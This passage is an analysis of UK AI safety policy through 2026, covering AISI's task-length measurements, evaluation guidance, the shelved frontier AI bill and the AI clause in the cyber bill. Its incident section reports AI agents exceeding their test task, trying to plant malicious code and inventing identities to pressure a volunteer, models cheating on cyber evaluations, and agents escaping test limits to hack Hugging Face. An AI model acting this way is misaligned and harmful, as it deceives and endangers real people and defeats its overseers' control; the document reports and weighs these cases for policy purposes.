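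The measurement concerns the length of certain computer tasks, not AI capabilities in general. The eight-month trend in AISI's December report ran from early 2023, while the newer estimate covers only the faster period since late 2024, so the difference between them doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up between November and February.

AISI also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them twelve. For most tasks, it relied on specialists' estimates of the time needed rather than timing people doing them. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all the longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process on each. The tasks were therefore too easy to show how far ahead of the trend the two models were.

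None of this casts much doubt on the acceleration. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, METR's tasks give a similar rate, and the two newest models performed above the trend. Kendall was roughly right about cyber and software tasks under test conditions. Her forecast for 2027 is less well supported, since AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction.

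### An incident in AISI's own tests

Eight days after Kendall left office, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), researchers had been running a cyber exercise, 122 times in all, across seven models that had access to the open internet and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten runs, AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) went beyond their task and took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

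In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Some runs contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without them. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and conceded that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. Afterwards it began adding live monitoring and tighter network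 controls, and said that researchers would have to justify internet access each time.

A week before the alert, AISI had reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A success rate is harder to interpret if some successes come from breaking the rules of the exercise.

### Grants and international guidance

AISI also funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants. New partners had joined, bringing the total funding from AISI and its partners to £27 million. When Kendall left five months later, it was too early to judge what the projects had achieved.

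AISI also coordinated an international network of similar institutes, whose ten members included the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In December 2025 the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Kendall promised in her RUSI speech that the network would publish guidance in July on how to evaluate models.

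It did so on time, although she had left office by then. AISI announced the guidance on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), after the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a practical manual for outside testers, advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, check automatic marking against human judgement, and try to get a model's best performance so that they do not underestimate its abilities.

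The guidance covers only tests that software marks automatically. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, and the special problems of testing agents. It therefore largely excludes the cyber ranges that made AISI's Mythos report famous. The network planned to cover agents next. The guidance is a sensible start for new testing bodies, but it does not set a standard for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

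### Access by consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged AISI "highly effective" but pointed out that it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit.

In November 2026 another select committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". It argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or that a company will disclose an incident. If AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees, nobody in government has the power to delay the release. In September, OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face,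 a site that hosts AI models. Onwurah then asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Defenders of the voluntary system can cite AISI's early access to Mythos. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave this access, and attributed it to the trust AISI had earned. Developers also have a reason to cooperate, because AISI has the technical skill to find faults they would want to fix. Legal powers would have limits, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee acknowledged, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

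Anthropic's choice of AISI is evidence of AISI's quality, but it doesn't show that AISI's access is secure, because the company could have chosen nobody. The arrangement works best with developers that already want outside testing and offers little protection against one that does not. AISI can test open-weight models without asking permission, but only once anyone can download them. In July 2026 it found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Even good access to the leading American models therefore gives the government only a limited time to prepare.

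AISI's move to the Cabinet Office put it alongside the AI Taskforce and closer to the prime minister, but gave it no power over developers. Its work on standards grew in October, when Narayan gave it a significant role in shaping international technical standards for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On the same day, AISI published its view of the safety practices that developers most urgently needed.

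In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, that AISI had taken until September to confirm a July request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. AISI gave evidence to Byrne's committee on 13 October, after representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had answered questions about how they worked with the institute.

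## The frontier AI bill that was never introduced

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A frontier AI bill would have kept that promise, but by December 2026 ministers had published neither a draft nor a consultation on its contents.

### From a pledge to a postponement

Within weeks of the election, the government softened its wording. In the King's Speech of July 2024 it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The policy analyst Horten (2024) pointed out in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?* that the briefing issued with the speech did not include an AI bill in its list of the session's bills. Horten thought ministers might have realised that the law would be hard to draft and would overlap with other bills,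 including one on cyber-security. The Financial Times had meanwhile reported that Kyle discussed the bill with Google, Microsoft and Apple, and that the government planned to have it ready by the end of the year.

Leading developers had already agreed voluntarily to let the government's institute test their models. That November, Kyle described his plan to make those agreements legally binding, so that companies such as OpenAI would have had to submit their models for testing. The bill would also have turned the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The plan was much narrower than the European Union's AI Act, which also regulates uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and policing.

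The bill was delayed throughout 2025. Early in the year ministers reportedly held it back to stay aligned with Donald Trump's new administration, and by June Kyle was planning a larger bill for a later session that would also cover copyright. The government had angered musicians, writers and many peers by proposing to let AI companies train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Including copyright would have made a fairly modest safety bill much harder to pass.

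Three months into the job, Kendall all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Ministers would instead use the Online Safety Act against harms from AI, amend a crime bill to deal with child sexual abuse material, and let AISI continue its work.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no frontier AI bill either. The government carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session, as Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) noted. That bill covers the cyber defences of essential services such as hospitals and power companies, and it gained an AI clause only after Kendall had left.

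### Online safety law and sandboxes

The Online Safety Act had its biggest test on AI in January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, at the request of users on Musk's social network, X. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X. Parliament had already made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the offence was not yet in force. Kendall announced that she would bring it into force at once. X restricted the feature within days. Narayan later cited the episode as an example of standing up to "the richest man in the world" and winning.

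The government had shown that it could act quickly under existing law against a visible harm on a service with many British users. Most of the dangers AISI tests for are different. Online safety law deals mainly with illegal or harmful material on internet services. It does not require developers to check before release whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and it does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

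Kendall's other legislative plan was to relax rules through sandboxes such as the proposed AI Growth Lab. These could help a hospital or law firm adopt AI sooner, and the supervision might reveal faults in a product. But companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, usually with a specific use in mind, and the sandbox would not oblige the developer of the underlying model to disclose or test anything.

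The Regulating for Growth Bill was to provide the legal basis for these trials. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, four days before Kendall left office, a Lords minister cited that bill and the work of AISI in reply. Labour had earlier promised binding rules for the most powerful developers, but this bill was intended to make regulation friendlier to growth.

### The argument over a British law

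Parliamentarians who wanted an AI law had different priorities. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, asked for a debate in January 2026 on keeping advanced AI controllable, with support from the campaign group ControlAI. He quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Holmes, also a Conservative, was more concerned with AI across the whole economy. He had proposed his own bill to create an AI authority, and in a June debate he pressed the government on the case for a cross-sector law (also on Parallel Parliament). In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah questioned whether voluntary commitments from developers were enough.

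In her RUSI speech in April, Kendall addressed the most drastic demand, a pause on AI, which she said people had called for, including in Parliament. She said a pause would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because Britain would be telling its inventors that it was closed to new ideas while other nations used the technology to its disadvantage. This is a good argument against Britain pausing alone, since American and Chinese developers would carry on, but it doesn't apply to the law proposed in Labour's manifesto, which would have regulated the companies and let them keep building.

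Ministers' more direct objection was that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed that law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this objection in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. Two months earlier Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, had told Parliament that ministers had spent recent weeks working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. The officials' fear was reasonable, because if access needed that much effort with no law in place, a hostile developer or administration could probably withdraw it.

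There is some evidence on how much regulation delays products. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article critical of the government, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith takes the figures as a warning, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU does have one, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. Even if the AI Act caused that whole difference, it would have affected one release in 25, which is far short of losing access to new models. The effect could grow as the EU enforces its rules, and a delay matters more if Britain needs the model for cyber-defence.

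Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers want British customers, so many would probably comply. But a company could obey a British testing law by launching in Britain a few months late, and AISI would then be examining a model that Americans were already using. A law would make AISI's access to models more certain with developers that are reluctant now, but might slow it with those that cooperate.

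Relations with Washington gave ministers another reason to wait. In the Tech Prosperity Deal, both governments had said they would support "pro-innovation" AI policy, and new duties on American companies would have been hard to reconcile with that. The United States suspended the deal anyway, over existing British rules and taxes. Holding back on AI legislation therefore gave Britain little protection, although a frontier law might well have added to American complaints.

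The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee challenged the government's reasoning on investment, arguing that Britain would not adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, as Kendall wanted, unless people trusted it. Recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems had damaged that trust. Polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had found strong public support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The polling does not show that people would use AI more under such a regulator, so the committee's argument is plausible but unproven.

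Rules for AI also date quickly. A statute that specified tests in 2024 would have needed rewriting by 2026, when Mythos Preview was completing AISI's expert-level exercises. The committee accepted this and called for more flexible regulation. Parliament can do this by putting general duties in an Act and leaving the details to secondary legislation, which ministers can change much more easily. But MPs and peers then have less say over what the law requires, and this became a complaint about the AI clause that Burnham's government proposed in October.

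### The AI clause in the cyber bill

Burnham's government early on rejected the most radical option, a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It was vaguer about lesser measures. Narayan wrote to Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".

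Narayan gave a fuller account on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London. He said that laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people to enforce them. He argued that governments needed expert institutions as well as laws, and that AISI was one such institution. The comparison also weakens his argument, because the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI does not.

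He promised in the speech to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not announce a frontier AI bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though he could not compel them to comply.

In his statement to Parliament that day, he committed the government to extending a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. He also said the government was planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. On legislation, he said only that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal better with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. One possibility was a system for reporting near misses.

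A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent more of them. An industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow.

Smith read the same clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refused. On this reading, a developer could fall within the law as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it.

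The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can intend a limited use and still write a clause that permits much more. The clause's reach would depend on regulations that did not yet exist. If Smith is right about the wording, it would come closer to Labour's original promise than anything Kendall proposed. It would still work differently from Kyle's plan. It would cover developers whose models essential services relied on, so it might not cover a dangerous model that no such service used.

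Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted the bill to go further. His amendments, published by UK Parliament, refer to a new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI. The clause would directly address AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill, but the government did not propose it.

### Ten gaps and four guardrails

Byrne's committee published a report on 18 November that identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several concerned the period before a model's release. Britain had not defined which harms and levels of risk were acceptable, and AISI had no statutory right of access to models. Nobody independently verified developers' safety claims, developers did not have to provide evidence of safety before a launch, and controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models were too weak.

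The committee also found that companies had no duty to report incidents and that the government had no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It said that irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, needed stronger safeguards. It also found too little protection for whistleblowers and inadequate arrangements for liability and compensation.

Kyle's bill, as he had described it, would have covered access to models and perhaps some of the verification, but not most of the list. The committee proposed targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, which together went much further than reviving the 2024 pledge. It asked the government to explain how these measures would fit together.

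Burnham adopted several of the committee's themes when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs, on 30 November. AISI had written to him the day before to say that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to control them. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud and added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript.

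Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

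None of the four guardrails became a legal duty in Britain. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. His firm promise on legislation was to pass the cyber bill, which would bring data centres and IT providers under tougher rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He told MPs that some in the industry were worried by the speed of progress and thought intervention was needed. That weakens the case for relying on requests alone, because a company that wants guardrails may still not want to accept them before its competitors do.

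Kendall published an essay, *Prepare or decline* (2026), on the same day. She asked the government to commit to the principle that humans will ultimately control AI. She also wanted more transparency about the most powerful models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, action where safety was compromised and openness about serious incidents. These demands overlap heavily with the gaps the committee identified. She wrote that AI had not been a top priority for the government so far, a criticism that covers her own ten months in charge of AI policy.

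Her view of legislation had not changed. The most powerful models come from the United States and China, so she thought that dealing with the most serious risks through British law alone "will not work". She wrote that an AI capable of killing people in Britain could do it just as easily from abroad. She wanted Britain to build an international consensus, and to start before the G20 summit of November 2027.

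Kendall is right that Parliament cannot stop a laboratory in California or Shanghai from training a dangerous model. But several of the measures she wanted do not require power over foreign laboratories. Britain could make developers liable for harm to British customers, protect whistleblowers in British offices, and require companies that sell AI in Britain to report serious incidents. A national law would also give Britain an example to show other countries, though ministers would have to weigh that benefit against the risk to AISI's access.

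On 6 December Reynolds rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, leaving much less room for a frontier law. He thought the duty would be counter-productive and said that no country could pass such a law by itself. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported him saying that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting them to go away. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

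The main measures then had the following status.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it means for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act and the offence of creating intimate images without consent | Law | No general duty to test models before release |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament | Mainly covers essential services, data centres and IT providers |
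| The government's AI clause for that bill | Proposed | Possible inspection and testing, depending on later regulations |
| Sandboxes under the Regulating for Growth Bill | Promised by Kendall's department | Relaxed rules for companies that choose to take part |
| Enforcement powers for AISI | Proposed by a peer | Standards and inspection |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed by a backbench MP, opposed by the government | An end to work on such systems |
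| Measures to close the committee's ten gaps | Urged by MPs | Duties before and after release |
| Burnham's four guardrails | Urged on companies and other countries | Voluntary unless governments agree to enforce them |
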